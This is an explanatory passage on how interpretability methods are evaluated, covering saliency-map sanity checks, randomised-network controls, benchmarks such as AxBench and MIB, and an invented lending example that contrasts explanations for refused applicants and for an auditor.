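Some tests apply to any explanation and don't require researchers to agree on a metric. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first, a randomisation test that guided backpropagation fails, replaces the trained weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. The heatmap should change in both tests.

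Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while a variant of Grad-CAM that uses guided backpropagation failed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. Both methods multiply by the input image, so the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap even after the researchers had randomised several layers. The old and new rankings of pixels remained similar if one ignored whether scores were positive or negative, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Whether these methods pass can therefore depend on whether the reader looks at the signs or only at which areas the heatmap highlights.

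*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the failures could come from the images and tasks in the tests rather than from the explanation methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea to circuits, classifiers trained on activations, and other explanations. A researcher chooses a score, applies the same method to B randomised networks, and calculates

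p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means the score is unlikely to come from the method and the network's architecture alone. Twenty randomised networks are enough for p to fall just below 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance. The researcher can also randomise only one block of layers, rotate a layer's activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy. The choice matters because these controls rule out different causes of the score.

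For example, the paper tested whether a small language model, Pythia, represents where places are. A linear model predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia's initial representations of place names, before any layer had processed them, with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Passing these representations through randomised layers lowered the R² to about 0.38, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with geographic information that was already in the initial representations.

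Passing these controls is only weak evidence that an explanation is good. A program that used a fixed formula to turn a network's weights into meaningless scores would pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, because its scores would change with the weights. In the earlier system with two redundant units, a circuit containing only one of them could easily outperform randomised networks and still give wrong answers about the other unit. The controls also don't test whether anyone can use the explanation.

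### Giving different methods the same job

Another approach is to give very different methods the same tasks and score the results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Gemma 2 language models. One task was to detect whether a text contains a given concept, and the other was to steer the model into writing about that concept. Detection scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, and steering scores from 0 to 2.

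| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The sparse autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.92 when the researchers chose the feature that worked best on labelled examples, so its low score was partly due to the features' labels. Prompting was by far the best of the three ways to steer, but it explains nothing about the network. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

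*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding mechanisms in neural networks, using four tasks and five models. The best method for locating where a network stores a variable was one trained on that variable, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single units. The benchmark gives circuits one score for doing the task well and another for behaving like the whole network. An engineer who wants to know which parts are useful needs the first score, while an investigator studying the network's mistakes needs the second, because the circuit has to make the same mistakes.

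*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes comparing explanation methods of different kinds by how well they predict a model's output. It turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new cases. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rankings of four methods had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.43 with two established faithfulness metrics. The paper also reports the best score any additive explanation could have achieved, which helps because a poor score can be due to the model rather than the explanation method, as happened when a weighted sum was used to approximate the product of two inputs.

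These benchmarks test detecting, steering, locating and predicting, but they don't measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviews 15 surveys and suggests measuring "appropriate trust", meaning how well people accept a model's correct predictions and reject its mistakes. Researchers can score any kind of explanation this way. But the review found no agreed threshold for a good score, so the best-scoring method might still not be good enough. The measure also suits a loan officer better than an applicant, because the applicant has no say in whether the bank follows the prediction.

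### One lender and two rankings

American law requires lenders who refuse an applicant to send a notice stating the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to Shanklin and colleagues, these notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short. The two purposes can favour different explanations. In an invented example, a lender has made 1,000 loans, knows which borrowers defaulted, and has checked what its new network would have decided in each case.

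| Borrowers | Number | Network's decision | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few late payments, low debts | 500 | Approves all | 25 |
| Few late payments, high debts | 200 | Approves 100 men, refuses 100 women | 40 men, 55 women |
| Many late payments, low debts | 200 | Refuses all | 120 |
| Many late payments, high debts | 100 | Refuses all (50 men, 50 women) | 80 |

The lender considers three explanations. The first is an attribution that gives Shapley values for each refusal, using an approved man with few late payments and low debts as the baseline. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a similar method, which compares each refused applicant with an approved reference profile and lists the factors with the largest scores. The second is a surrogate, a decision tree with two leaves that refuses anyone with many late payments. It matches the network on 900 of the 1,000 cases, and no tree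 with fewer than four leaves does better. The third is a scorecard that would replace the network and use the same rule as the tree.

Refused applicants use the explanation to work out which changes would have got them the loan. They have no training and two minutes to read. We judge each method by how many applicants would choose changes that reverse the network's decision, which the lender can check by rerunning the network with those changes. We assume that applicants read carefully and fix every problem within their power that the explanation gives a positive score.

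The attribution then works for all 400 people the network refuses. A woman with few late payments gets half a point for debts and half for her sex, and lowering her debts would get her the loan. A woman with both problems gets two thirds of a point for late payments and a sixth each for debts and sex, so she fixes both problems, which she needs to do to get the loan. If her notice listed only the largest score, she would fix only her late payments and the network would refuse her again. The tree's advice is right for 250 people, but it misleads the 50 women with both problems and wrongly implies that the network approved the 100 women with high debts alone. The scorecard does no better, because it didn't make these decisions.

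An auditor instead wants to know which of the same 1,000 people would get a different decision from the lender's future system if they were of the other sex. She is trained and has an afternoon to read either the rule or all the refusal notices. Her score is the number of people she gets right.

If the lender keeps the network, sex affects the decisions for the 200 people with few late payments and high debts. From the attribution, she correctly identifies the 100 women among them but misses the 100 men, who received no refusal notice. She also wrongly includes the 50 women with both problems, whom the network would refuse even if they were men, so she is right about 850 people. The tree doesn't mention sex, so she misses all 200 and is right about 800. If the lender switches to the scorecard, sex no longer affects any decision, and she can tell this from the rule for all 1,000 people.

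| Explanation | Refused applicants who learn what to change | People the auditor gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 400 of 400 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Surrogate tree | 250 of 400 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Scorecard in place of the network | 250 of 400 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The attribution is best for the applicants, and the scorecard is best for the auditor. Both purposes are defensible, and anyone can check both columns.

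Switching to the scorecard also lowers accuracy by one percentage point, a drawback the other two don't have. If a refusal counts as a prediction of default, the network predicts 790 of the loans correctly and the scorecard 780. The lender would approve 100 more women, of whom 55 would default. If only 45 of them had defaulted, switching would have raised accuracy by one point.

The results also depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. If the lender compared each woman with an approved woman, sex would get a score of zero in every notice. The applicants would still learn what to change, but the auditor would be right about only 800 people. The official guidance on these notices gives two examples, one using the average of applicants at or just above the passing score and the other using the average of all applicants, but it doesn't prescribe a particular comparison.

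These counts assume a perfect reader. In a real trial, the lender would assign people to the explanations at random, give one group no explanation, and give another group notices generated from a network with random weights. It would also show the auditor some systems that discriminate and some that don't, so that she couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. As another control, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex. She would then get all 1,000 right without any explanation, so for this question an explanation helps her only if it's quicker than submitting pairs.
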